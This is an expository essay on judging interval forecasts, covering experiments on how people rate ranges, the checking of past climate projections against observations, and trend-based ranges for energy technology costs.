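Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), propose that people weigh accuracy against informativeness when they choose how precise to be. They tested this in three studies in which participants ranked estimates. In one example, participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", learned that the answer was 159, and said which estimate was better. Yaniv and Foster report that 90% chose 140–150, although it was wrong. According to Teigen and colleagues, 90% also preferred a narrow but wrong range of 730–780 miles to a correct range of 700–1500 miles for the air distance from Chicago to New York, which is 713 miles.

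The interval score can help decide whether this preference is a mistake. The participants didn't know what coverage the ranges were meant to have, so the table gives each pair's scores both as 80% ranges and as 95% ranges.

| Range | Truth | Score as an 80% range | Score as a 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140–150 countries | 159 | 100 | 370 |
| 50–300 countries | 159 | 250 | 250 |
| 730–780 miles | 713 | 220 | 730 |
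| 700–1500 miles | 713 | 800 | 800 |

At the 80% level, a proper score strongly favors the narrow range in both cases, as did 90% of participants. At 95%, it favors the narrow range only for the distance, and only slightly. Preferring the narrow range is therefore sensible unless somebody has promised near-certainty. Much also depends on what the range is for. Someone who ordered a chair for each member country based on the upper end of 140–150 would be nine chairs short.

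The distance question is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants may have preferred the narrow range for its more accurate midpoint. The wide range's midpoint, 1,100 miles, is 387 miles off, while the narrow range's is 42 miles off. In the United Nations question, the midpoints are off by 14 and 16, so width is a much more plausible explanation for the preference there.

If recipients like narrow ranges, forecasters have a reason to supply them. Yaniv and Foster point out that a forecaster gets credit for being informative immediately, but gets credit for accuracy only once the outcome is known. With a ten-year forecast, she may have left her job by then. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who were free to choose the precision of their answers often gave ones they weren't confident in so as to be informative, particularly when they knew little. When "don't know" was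 an option, people could use it to avoid choosing between being informative and being confident, but a client who has paid for an arrival date will rarely accept that answer.

This explains why a forecaster might publish a narrow range, but it doesn't justify mislabeling it. A range that she would bet on at even odds can be useful if readers know that, but labeling it "95%" misleads them. The trade-off also can't fully explain narrow ranges, since hit rates were still 57% instead of 80% when people were asked for each end separately.

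The width of a range is informative even when its stated confidence level is wrong. In the 95% study, the widths of each person's ranges correlated with the sizes of their errors across questions, at 0.76 on average on a log scale. Yaniv and Foster therefore suggest reading an intuitive range as a prediction of how large the error will be. By that reading, a technology forecaster who gives one machine a range three times as wide as another's is probably right about which is harder to predict.

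### Verdicts after the event

Once people know the outcome, they judge a forecast mostly by whether the outcome fell inside its range. Teigen and colleagues call this the boundary effect. In one of their five experiments, 248 American online workers read that geologist A predicted with 50% probability that floodwater would extend 4 to 7 km, while geologist B predicted 2 to 9 km with 90% probability. They then learned that the water had reached 2, 3, 8 or 9 km, all outside A's range and inside B's or at its edge. On a scale from 1 (completely wrong) to 7 (completely correct), B's forecast averaged 6.06 and A's averaged 3.17.

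But A and B could easily have had almost the same forecast in mind. A bell curve centred on 5.5 km with half its probability between 4 and 7 km has 90% of its probability between about 1.8 and 9.2 km. Any score applied to the full distributions would give the two geologists almost the same result, but participants penalised A for reporting the middle half of the distribution.

In another experiment, 180 Norwegian psychology students rated two hydrologists' predictions of how much a lake would rise. One predicted that it would most likely rise by 40 cm, and the other that it would most likely rise by 20 to 60 cm. Ratings of the first prediction fell steadily as the outcome moved from 40 to 70 cm. Ratings of the second were about the same for 40, 50 and 60 cm, then dropped at 70 cm. Ratings of the hydrologists' expertise and trustworthiness followed the same pattern.

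Treating all outcomes inside a range alike has some justification, since the interval score does the same. In several of the experiments, participants also judged larger misses more harshly, as the score does. Unlike the score, they barely penalized wide ranges and ignored the stated probability. The interval score has no sudden drop at the boundary of a range, but it is harder to tell whether participants' judgments do, because the lake scenario used rises of 60 cm and 70 cm and did not test one of 61 cm.

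In one experiment, 170 students each saw one of two versions of a geologist's flood forecast. The wide version predicted that the water would reach 2 to 8 km, most likely 5, and the narrow one 5 to 7 km, most likely 6. The water reached 8 km. Students rated the wide forecast as more correct, although the narrow one's most likely value was closer to the outcome. Half of them were also told the probability of the range they saw, 90% for the wide one and 70% for the narrow one, but this made no detectable difference. If we fit bell curves to the ranges, the two forecasts are close, and which one did better depends on the score. Lower is better for both the CRPS and the logarithmic score. The narrow forecast has the better CRPS (1.47 km against 2.05 km), while the wide one has a slightly better logarithmic score (2.87 against 3.03).

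These students favoured a wide range that contained the outcome, whereas Yaniv and Foster's participants favoured a narrow range that missed it. The results probably differ because Teigen and colleagues asked how correct a forecast was, while Yaniv and Foster asked which estimate was better. A reviewer could therefore praise or blame the same technology forecast, depending on which question they have in mind. Numeracy doesn't seem to help, as the more numerate students distinguished even more sharply between wide and narrow ranges.

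The forecaster's wording can weaken the effect. When 195 students filled in the amount that the lake "can" rise, most wrote 60 cm, but the students still judged the statement fairly accurate after a rise of 70 cm. Published technology ranges that say what a price "could" reach may be judged just as leniently. All this evidence comes from one team's short stories about floods and volcanoes, judged by students and online workers, so the size of the effect among professional reviewers is unknown. Sorting outcomes into inside and outside the range is common among professionals, though, since every researcher who computes a hit rate does it.

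### Trust in a forecaster who gives a range

Forecasters may leave out the range for fear of looking unsure. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, tested this in 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and then rated it or chose between two advisors. Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but they did not dislike advice given as a range or a numerical probability. However, people disliked it when a confident-seeming advisor added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*.

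In a larger follow-up, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people act on such advice. They ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants. In ten of them, online workers predicted scores or hits in upcoming games for small cash bonuses. The workers then saw an advisor's best guess, with or without a range, and in most of the studies could submit it in place of their own. Adding a range made them about 3 percentage points more likely to submit the advisor's guess. The effect was positive in nine of the ten sports studies and statistically significant in five. It is small, but it contradicts the fear that people are less likely to follow advice when the advisor admits uncertainty.

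The range also helped when the researchers had deliberately made the advice bad, and a 75% range helped as much as a 95% range. A published range can therefore earn a forecaster some trust that her record doesn't justify. Together with the boundary effect, these results suggest that a forecaster who moderately widens her range loses little persuasiveness when she publishes it and looks better once the outcome is known.

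The way a forecast is presented affects how much of its uncertainty readers take in. *Uncertainty Communication*, a working paper on central banks, tested several formats, including point forecasts, ranges and fan charts, on experts and UK households. Fan charts, which shade several probability bands around a central line, did best overall, although a 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting had recommended dropping them.

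Gaertig and Simmons review earlier studies which found that people prefer overconfident advisors to well-calibrated ones when feedback about accuracy is hard to get. Readers of technology forecasts wait years for that feedback, whereas sports fans get it within days. Rude (2023) suggests that the conflicting results may depend on whether people see the uncertainty as chance or as something an expert ought to know. Readers could see the arrival date of a new machine either way, so a forecaster who gives a wide range for it may look honest to some and ignorant to others.

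## Climate projections checked against observations

Most of the experiments on judging ranges used trivia questions or hypothetical floods. Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970, so a judge can compare decades of projections with thermometer readings. These projections depend on assumed emissions, so a fair check must also account for how actual emissions differed from those assumptions.

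### Two tests of 17 projections

Hausfather and colleagues searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave a series of future global temperatures and the carbon dioxide concentrations used to project them. They found 14 projections in 11 papers and added the main projections from the IPCC's first three reports (1990, 1995 and 2001). These criteria don't depend on how a projection turned out, so the sample doesn't favour famous successes or failures. They compared each projection with observations from its publication to 2017, or to the projection's final year if that came earlier.

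The first test compares projected and observed warming over time. A projection counts as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two trends includes zero. Ten of the 17 projections meet this standard. Of the other seven, four had too much warming and three had too little.

The second test allows for wrong inputs. A climate model needs a path of forcing, the push on the planet's energy balance, in watts per square metre. In eight of the 17 projections, forcing rose significantly faster or more slowly than it did in reality. To remove this error, Hausfather and colleagues look at the transient climate response, or TCR. This is the warming at the time when carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1% a year, which takes about 70 years. Their comparisons cover much shorter periods, so they calculate an "implied" TCR,

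$$\text{implied TCR} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F},$$

where $\Delta T$ is the warming, $\Delta F$ is the rise in human-caused forcing over the same years, and 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In practice, they fit a straight line to temperature against forcing and use its slope. If the temperature rises by half a degree for each extra watt per square metre, the implied TCR is 1.85 °C. Past forcing is itself uncertain, so for the observations they combine five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of forcing.

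On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections are consistent with observations, including five that failed on the previous measure. One projection that passed on the previous measure fails on this one.

The average skill score is 0.69 on both measures. The no-change baseline misses by the whole observed trend, so a score of 0.69 means a projection missed by roughly 31% of that trend. Scores vary a lot between projections.

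| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 (consistent) | 0.41 (too high) |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 (too low) | 0.42 (too low) |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 (consistent) | 0.83 (consistent) |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 (too high) | 0.81 (consistent) |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 (too high) | 0.79 (consistent) |
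| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 (too low) | 0.28 (too high) |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 (consistent) | 0.86 (consistent) |

The 17 projections are far from independent, so treating 14 out of 17 as a hit rate of 82% would be misleading. They all concern the same planet over overlapping years, and five come from two papers by Hansen and his co-authors. If natural swings in the climate had cooled the 2000s and 2010s a little more, several projections could have failed together.

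### Hansen's three scenarios

The 1988 projection by Hansen and his co-authors featured in testimony to the US Congress and has drawn criticism ever since. Scenario B, which lies between the high-emissions Scenario A and the low-emissions Scenario C, is the fairest test of what they expected, so the IPCC's chart *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, in the Sixth Assessment Report, shows only B.

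Scenario B overstated the warming by about 54%. Its forcing rose 27% faster than the best estimate of the actual rate, mainly because it had too much methane and too many halocarbons, industrial gases that include the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Its carbon dioxide was close to the observed level.

The model projected 1.54 times the observed warming from 1.27 times the observed forcing, so it produced roughly 21% too much warming per unit of forcing, which agrees with its skill score of 0.79. The excess forcing explains a little over half of the overshoot in warming. The remaining 21% is within the error bars, so Hausfather and colleagues call the result consistent with observations. Allowing for the mismatch between modelled air temperatures and measured sea-surface temperatures would reduce this remainder to about 13%.

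The other two scenarios show the limits of this correction. Scenario A's forcing rose 97% too fast, but its skill score implies that it overstated warming by only about 62%. Dividing as before gives about 18% too little warming per unit of forcing. The model therefore appears too insensitive in Scenario A, although it appeared too sensitive in Scenario B with the same physics. This can happen because the oceans take decades to warm, so temperature lags behind when forcing rises quickly.

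In Scenario C, forcing is roughly constant after 2000, but the model keeps warming because its oceans are still responding to the earlier increase. This inflates the implied TCR. Scenario C also scores better than B on temperature alone, 0.66 against 0.48. Someone who checked only the temperature might conclude that C had come true, although it assumed drastic emissions cuts that never happened.

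### The IPCC's 1990 range

The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* introduces its main figures with the words "we predict". It forecast that under Business-as-Usual emissions, the global temperature would rise by about 0.3 °C per decade during the next century, with an "uncertainty range" of 0.2 to 0.5 °C per decade. The temperature would be about 1 °C above the 1990 level by 2025.

A judge first has to decide which rate to use as the best estimate. The figure of 0.3 °C per decade is an average over a century, and the summary said that the rise would not be steady. The projected rise of 1 °C by 2025 works out at 0.29 °C per decade. An older check by Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, used 0.25 °C as the best estimate for the early decades. The observed rate also depends on the temperature record and period used. Hansen's Scenario B had a trend of 0.28 °C per decade, so an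 overshoot of 54% implies warming of about 0.18 °C per decade between 1988 and 2017. The economist Ross McKitrick gets 0.20 °C for the same years from one of the warmer records.

Depending on these choices, the best estimate was 25% to 67% too high. The skill score of 0.63 implies an error of about 37%. The estimate was still much better than an extrapolation of the past trend. The 1990 summary gave warming over the previous 100 years as 0.3 to 0.6 °C, or 0.03 to 0.06 °C per decade, and a forecast that continued at that rate would have missed at least two thirds of the warming that followed.

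The observed rate of 0.18 to 0.20 °C is at the lower limit of the IPCC's range or just below it. Using data to about 2011, Skeptical Science found a rate of 0.15 ± 0.08 °C, which is below the range, although its uncertainty overlaps it. Rapid warming since then has probably raised the trend since 1990 above 0.2 °C.

Observations outside the 1990 range would be weak evidence of overconfidence in any case, because the range had no probability attached, as the IPCC (2007) notes in its history of these reports. The 1990 summary calls the range a "subjective assessment" and says that it covers only the calculation of the climate's response. It leaves out uncertainty about how emissions turn into concentrations and about whether warming itself releases more greenhouse gases. The range also applied to the Business-as-Usual scenario, so it was not meant to cover errors in the assumed emissions path.

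Forcing in the 1990 projection rose 55% faster than it did in reality. Dividing the projected warming range by 1.55 gives 0.13 to 0.32 °C per decade, with a best estimate of 0.19 °C. The observed rate is almost exactly equal to this adjusted best estimate. This is only a rough conversion, because Hansen's scenarios show that warming is not strictly proportional to forcing.

The projection therefore represented the physics well. It overestimated warming by 37% and forcing by 55%, which implies about 12% too little warming per unit of forcing, consistent with its skill score of 0.86.

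Part of this success came from judgment. Climate models at the time projected that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause 1.9 to 5.2 °C of warming, with most results close to 4 °C. But the IPCC chose 2.5 °C as its best estimate, partly because the warming of the previous century suggested a lower value. If it had used the typical model result, its projection would have overshot by more.

### Objections to the corrected results

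McKitrick argues that the second test of Hausfather and colleagues uses the wrong kind of regression. In his analysis, temperatures fluctuate around a trend and return to it, whereas shocks to forcing don't fade. Regressing temperature on forcing can therefore make an estimate look far more precise than it is. He instead regresses yearly changes in temperature on yearly changes in forcing. The models still don't differ significantly from the observations, but the confidence intervals for the observed TCR now include zero, negative values and implausibly high ones. He concludes that the data series are too short and unstable to test the models in this way.

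This is a serious objection to the precision of the result, but it doesn't show that the models were wrong. McKitrick concedes that his method discards a lot of information. Greenhouse warming shows up as a slow rise over decades, while year-to-year changes mostly reflect short-term variability. There is also a physical reason to expect a straight line, because, as Hausfather and colleagues explain, temperature should be roughly proportional to forcing if forcing changes slowly and the deep ocean's temperature stays about the same. The objection also doesn't affect their first test, which doesn't use forcing.

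McKitrick also objects to that first test because the eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the early 1990s, near the start of the comparison, and so steepened the observed trend. When he removes the effects of volcanoes and of El Niño, a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific, the trend for 1988 to 2017 falls from 0.20 to 0.15 °C per decade. Hansen's Scenario B and the IPCC's 1990 projection then significantly overstate the warming, while the IPCC's 1995 projection significantly understates it. However, the difference between his two observed trends is not statistically significant. He justifies the adjustment by saying that climate projections don't simulate such eruptions, but Hausfather and colleagues note that Scenarios B and C did include volcanic events.

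A broader worry is that anyone who corrects the inputs afterwards could make a failed projection look accurate. RealClimate's *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future* (2019), by a co-author of the study, acknowledges that the right correction is "not totally obvious". Different forcings may have different effects per watt, and nobody knows exactly how much aerosols, the fine particles in polluted air, have cooled the planet. For the 1990 report, Skeptical Science's correction for greenhouse gases lowered the best estimate from 0.25 to 0.20 °C per decade, equivalent to projected forcing having risen 25% too fast. Hausfather and colleagues, using later data and a fuller set of forcings, put the excess at 55%.

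The best defence against the worry that a correction was designed to favour the models is to apply the same one to every projection, including those that had already done well. Hausfather and colleagues did this, and their correction improved the skill scores of eight projections, worsened those of another eight and left one unchanged. Given these mixed results, the correction is unlikely to have been designed to favour the models.

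The number of consistent projections rose from 10 to 14 while the average skill stayed the same, which may be partly because the error bars grew. The uncertainty interval for the skill score is wider on the forcing measure for 13 of the 17 projections. For the IPCC's 2001 projection, it runs from −0.13 to 0.98, so the projection may have been nearly perfect or slightly worse than assuming no response at all, yet it still counts as consistent. Passing a test with such wide intervals is weak evidence that a model is accurate, and a judge should report the skill score and its interval alongside the verdict.

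Correcting the inputs also doesn't help people who needed to know how warm it would get. The 1990 summary says that policymakers wanted clear guidance, so its authors were asked for best estimates wherever possible. A city that designed its drains for 0.3 °C per decade planned for the wrong amount of warming, even if the physics was good. Governments deciding whether to cut emissions, however, could influence the emissions path that the projection assumed. For them, the IPCC gave three more paths with increasing controls, on which warming would average about 0.2 °C per decade or as little as 0.1 °C, but it published a range only for Business-as-Usual.

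The IPCC stated its condition in advance, so the condition was not an excuse invented afterward. The Business-as-Usual scenario did not look extreme in 1990, because national forecasts of carbon dioxide and methane emissions added up to totals 10% to 20% higher. But the scenario turned out too high, partly because the IPCC had not foreseen the phase-out of CFCs in its first report, as it acknowledged in 2007.

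McKitrick's strongest point may be that these input errors kept recurring. He argues that observed carbon dioxide has followed the bottom of the IPCC's scenarios since the 1990s, although few policies restrained emissions. Hausfather and colleagues also find that most of the old projections overstated future carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest a bias rather than bad luck, and conditional evaluation removes that bias from the result. The judge should therefore evaluate the inputs as well, even though it is disputed whether emissions scenarios ought to carry probabilities.

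### When errors cancel

Mitchell's 1970 projection scores among the best for temperature despite scoring among the worst for physics. Like the other early models, it included carbon dioxide but no other greenhouse gases, so its forcing rose too slowly. It also assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing instantly, when the ocean actually absorbs heat and delays the warming. The first error made the projection too cool and the second made it too warm, and the two nearly cancelled.

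Nic Lewis, commenting on McKitrick's post, applies this argument to early models generally. Since 1970, total forcing has grown more than 50% faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone. A model that included only carbon dioxide and correctly projected both its concentration and the temperature must therefore have had a TCR more than 50% too high. The logic is sound, but of the 1970s projections, only Mitchell's matched the observed growth in carbon dioxide. Most of the others assumed faster growth, which partly compensated for the gases they left out. Hausfather and colleagues find that four more models from that decade have an implied TCR consistent with the observed range, but at its high end.

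Sawyer's 1972 projection did equally well on both measures, but RealClimate calls its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous". Rasool and Schneider's 1971 model failed on both measures because its sensitivity was far too low. Schneider identified the problems in 1975, and his 1981 projection with Thompson had a skill score of 0.82 for warming per unit of forcing.

A sea-level projection can also be close to the measured total even when its estimates of the individual contributions are off. Torbjörn Törnqvist of Tulane University and three colleagues compared the projections in the IPCC's second report, published in 1996, with satellite measurements. The report's most likely value for the rise since then was 8 cm, and the satellites measured 9 cm, according to heise online's *Climate change*. But the report had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by 2 cm, so its estimate for the other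 contributions must have been about 1 cm too high, allowing for rounding.

The error in the ice-sheet projections matters because ice sheets could add far more water in the future. *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* (Plaisance, 2025) reports that Greenland alone contributed nearly 2 cm to sea-level rise. SciTechDaily adds that Greenland's ice has flowed into the ocean faster than expected, and that current projections include a small, uncertain chance of catastrophic ice-sheet collapse this century. An accurate projection of the total rise over 30 years is therefore limited evidence that today's models can predict the next 70.

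Not all sea-level projections from the 1990s did well. Under Business-as-Usual, the IPCC's 1990 summary projected an average rise of about 6 cm per decade over the next century, with a range of 3 to 10 cm. The observed rise of 9 cm in about three decades is at the very bottom of that range and half the best estimate. The comparison is a little unfair because the projected rate is an average over a century in which the rise should speed up. But the same summary projected about 20 cm by 2030, or 5 cm per decade, which is still above the observed rate.

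Regional results are similar. Camargo, in *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations*, filtered natural variability out of satellite data and found that projections and observations agreed within the 90% confidence interval over 96% of the ocean's area. Yet the projections tended to overestimate the rise caused by added water. Although 96% is higher than 90%, it doesn't prove that the intervals were too wide, because neighbouring stretches of ocean rise and fall together.

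### Model spread and assessed range

Climate reports often contain several ranges for the same quantity, so anyone judging the forecasts has to decide which range the scientists endorsed. The IPCC's 2001 report projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the 21st century. That range combined six emissions scenarios with nine climate models and had no stated likelihood. The IPCC's 2007 report described this as a failure in dealing with uncertainty, and its own ranges were 90% confidence intervals unless otherwise stated.

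The distinction became more important with the models for the Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. The report drew on the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP6), in which research groups around the world run their models under common rules. *Increased risk of near term global warming* notes that in a third of these models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually causes more than 4.5 °C of warming, the upper limit of the previous report's "likely" range. On average, the CMIP6 models show about 25% faster warming since 1970 than observations do, according to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, a December 2025 analysis by Zeke Hausfather.

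The IPCC combined model results with observed warming and separate evidence on climate sensitivity to produce an assessed range, instead of using the models' raw spread as its projection. The raw spread is a poor substitute for a probability distribution because nobody sampled the models at random. Of the 31 CMIP6 models listed in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026), six have a transient climate response (TCR) above the IPCC's "very likely" range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C, and none has one below it.

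Boardman and colleagues also calculate their own range. Between the decades around 1980 and 2019, warming in the 31 models ranged from 0.54 to 1.52 °C, and models with more warming generally had a higher TCR. They fit a line to this relationship and use the observed warming to find the most plausible TCR, then apply the same method to future temperatures. The table gives warming above pre-industrial levels on a middle emissions path, with 90% ranges for the assessed and observation-based estimates and the equivalent spread for the raw models.

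| Source of the range | Around 2030 | Around 2050 | Around 2090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw CMIP6 models | 1.6 °C (1.0–2.3) | 2.1 °C (1.5–3.0) | 2.9 °C (2.1–4.0) |
| IPCC assessment | 1.5 °C (1.2–1.8) | 2.0 °C (1.6–2.5) | 2.7 °C (2.1–3.5) |
| Boardman and colleagues | 1.4 °C (0.9–1.9) | 1.9 °C (1.4–2.5) | 2.7 °C (1.8–3.5) |

If emissions follow this path and warming reaches 2.7 °C around 2050, that warming will be within the raw spread of model results but outside the IPCC's assessed range. That should count as a miss for the IPCC, because the assessed range is the one it put forward. For the same reason, critics shouldn't blame the IPCC for the results of the hottest models, which it deliberately discounted.

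An assessed range can still be too narrow. *Accounting for Pacific climate variability increases projected global warming* warns that natural swings lasting decades affect the observed trend and can bias any projection based on it. The choice of temperature record also affects projections. In *Reduced Complexity Model Intercomparison Project Phase 2*, simple climate models gave noticeably warmer projections when researchers fitted them to a newer, warmer version of one record. The paper cautions that fitting models to observations could make projections overconfident.

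A good match with the past also shouldn't count as a success for models chosen because they match it. Hausfather's 2025 analysis includes a version of CMIP6 without the hot models, which respond too strongly. This version warms at close to the observed rate since 1970, but that is largely expected once the hot models are removed, so the selection can be tested only against later years.

### The latest comparisons

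The world warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade between 2011 and 2025, roughly twice the typical rate since 1970. Hausfather compares observations with three generations of models for every starting year from 1970 to 2011. The models for the IPCC's 2007 report, known as CMIP3, match the observed warming since 1970 almost exactly. The next generation, CMIP5, simulates warming about 10% too fast over that period, but the observations are well within the models' spread.

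Much of that agreement between models and observations covers years that had already happened when the models were run. Modellers ran CMIP3 around 2004 and CMIP5 around 2011, using historical data on greenhouse gases and volcanoes up to 2000 and 2005 respectively. Observed warming moves above the 5th-to-95th-percentile range of the CMIP3 models for trends that start between 2002 and 2004, depending on the temperature record. It exceeds the CMIP5 models' 95th percentile over the past 18 years. Both generations have therefore warmed too slowly in the period that tests them as forecasts. The same recent heat caused both misses, so they are not independent. The full CMIP6 set, which is the least accurate for warming since 1970, comes closest to the warming of the past two decades.

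An earlier comparison, *How well have CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6 future climate projections portrayed the recently observed warming*, found that all three generations of projections showed slightly less warming than occurred over land up to 2020. It notes that natural variability can dominate in periods of 20 years or less.

Hausfather thinks it is too early to say the hot models were right. The 15-year trend began with a strong La Niña, the cool counterpart of El Niño, in 2011, and 2024 had a moderately strong El Niño, so some of the acceleration is probably temporary. He puts the current rate of human-caused warming closer to 0.3 °C per decade. An earlier gap between models and observations also gives reason for caution. Warming seemed to slow between 1998 and 2012, and critics said the models ran too hot, but much of that gap later disappeared, partly because researchers corrected for a switch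 from ship to buoy measurements. Observed warming now exceeds the models' projections by more than it fell short of them in 2012.

Boardman and colleagues tested whether the recent heat should change the estimated range for the transient climate response (TCR). Adding the years 2020 to 2024 raised their best estimate only from 1.76 to 1.81 °C and moved the 90% range from 1.21–2.30 °C to 1.28–2.33 °C. They conclude that the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 don't justify raising the likely ranges. If they have underestimated natural variability by as much as the most extreme model suggests, their range widens to 1.18–2.42 °C, almost the same as the IPCC's.

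Their results also allow an early check of the 1990 report's projections for around 2030. A box on regional climate in that report uses a best estimate of 1.8 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2030, with a low estimate 30% lower and a high estimate 50% higher, or a range of about 1.3 to 2.7 °C. If warming around 2030 matches the 1.4 °C that Boardman and colleagues expect, the best estimate will have been 0.4 °C too high and the outcome will be just inside the range. The miss will be larger if the forecast is judged by the report's main text, which gives about 2 °C above pre-industrial levels by 2025.

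## Energy technology costs: experts and trend models tested

Forecasters of energy technology costs mostly ask specialists or extend the past trend, because no theory predicts what a solar panel will cost in ten years the way physics predicts how much greenhouse gases warm the planet. Both methods can produce a range with a stated probability, and some of these ranges are now old enough to check.

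*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested ranges from expert elicitations and from four trend models against observed costs in 2019. The model forecasts started in various past years. The six technologies were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser (a device that splits water to make hydrogen), according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary from CORDIS, the European Union's research information service.

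The forecasts looked at most ten years ahead, and their ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so they should have contained about 90% of outcomes. CMCC, one of the institutes involved, reports in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the models' ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. Some of the four models did better than others, and some of the expert ranges also contained the 2019 cost. The models' medians were closer than the experts' to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies. But the medians from both experts and models were above the observed cost for five of the six.

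Five of the six costs came in below the median, but this is only limited evidence that the medians were too high. If each cost were equally likely to land above or below its median, independently of the others, five or more would land below about 11% of the time. The outcomes also weren't independent, since two of the technologies are types of wind power, two are types of electrolyser, and all six costs are from the same year. Meng and colleagues think the shared error probably came from structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. If so, several of the misses have the same cause. Meng and colleagues also warn against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

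The models' better coverage may be partly due to wider ranges. When Meng and colleagues used both methods to forecast the 2030 costs of ten energy technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower. But wider ranges can't explain why the models' medians were closer to observed costs, so the models probably had some other advantage too. An average interval score would reflect both the wider ranges and this other advantage.

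### How a trend becomes a range

Each trend model in this test uses one of two rules. Under Moore's law, as cost forecasters use the term, a technology's cost falls by about the same percentage every year. The name comes from a narrower prediction by Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under Wright's law, from a 1936 paper, cost falls by the same percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production (the total amount ever made) doubles.

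Moore's law and Wright's law are hard to tell apart while production grows steadily. Suppose the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production grows by 30% a year. Under Wright's law, the cost then falls by about 8% every year, and Moore's law also assumes a constant yearly fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from the two rules and found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Their agreement is therefore little reason for extra confidence. Their forecasts diverge when production speeds up or stalls, and Wright's law then needs a separate forecast of production, which can also be wrong.

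Neither rule gives a range until the forecaster decides how costs deviate from the trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed drift $\mu$ plus a random shock with standard deviation $\sigma$. The shocks accumulate, so a rise in cost this year also raises the expected cost in every later year.

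The forecaster doesn't know the drift, so she uses the average change over the past $m$ years, $\hat\mu$, and extends it $\tau$ years ahead. Her error in log cost is

$$\tau(\mu-\hat\mu) + n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_\tau,$$

where $n_1$ to $n_\tau$ are the future shocks. Each shock adds $\sigma^2$ to the variance, for a total of $\sigma^2\tau$. The average of $m$ past changes has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and multiplying an error by $\tau$ multiplies its variance by $\tau^2$. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the two parts add up:

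$$\text{variance of the forecast error} = \sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right).$$

For a technology with an estimated drift of −0.1 a year, yearly shocks of $\sigma = 0.1$ and ten past changes in the data, the central forecast ten years ahead is $e^{-1}$, or 37% of today's cost. The variance is 0.01 × (10 + 10) = 0.2, so the standard deviation is 0.447. The 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, from 18% to 77% of today's cost.

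The forecaster also has to estimate $\sigma$ from the same ten changes. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond replace the bell curve with Student's t, a similar distribution with fatter tails. This widens the range a little.

| Years ahead | Central forecast (% of today's cost) | 90% range, $\sigma$ known | 90% range, $\sigma$ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 76–108 | 75–110 |
| 5 | 61 | 39–95 | 37–100 |
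| 10 | 37 | 18–77 | 16–84 |
| 20 | 14 | 4–48 | 3–56 |

At ten years, half the variance comes from future shocks and half from uncertainty about the drift. At 20 years, uncertainty about the drift accounts for two thirds. A forecaster who treats the past trend as exact would publish a 90% range of 22% to 62% for ten years ahead, but by the formula that range would contain the outcome only about 76% of the time. She could make this mistake without the psychological overconfidence seen in laboratory experiments.

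Earlier studies of Moore's law typically fitted a straight line to the logarithms of past costs and treated deviations from it as temporary noise. Because these deviations don't accumulate, a ten-year range is barely wider than a one-year range if the slope is well known. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts than this model on average, especially at short horizons.

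The random walk is also vulnerable to an unusual first or last cost in the window. Its average of ten yearly changes depends only on those two costs, because the costs in between cancel out. If a shortage has pushed up the latest price, the forecast starts too high and also falls too slowly.

The formula also assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last. Farmer and Lafond found good evidence that cost changes are positively correlated from year to year, and they extended the formula to allow for it. With a correlation of 0.4 between successive changes, a value chosen here for illustration, the extended formula widens the ten-year range in the example from 18–77% to 14–95%, and the top of that range is close to no progress.

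Farmer and Lafond's central forecast is a median, which affects how a judge should score it. In the ten-year example with $\sigma$ known, the median is 37% of today's cost, the mean is 41% and the most likely value is 30%. They chose the median partly because it doesn't require an estimate of the variance. At very long horizons, uncertainty about the drift also eventually makes the mean rise without limit.

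The value of $\sigma$ in the example is realistic for a technology that improves this fast. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, and the fitted line gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.1 for a drift of −0.1. Solar modules had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. A forecaster who gives equally wide ranges to fast-improving and slow-improving technologies is therefore probably too confident about the fast-improving ones.

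### Backtests and forecasts published at the time

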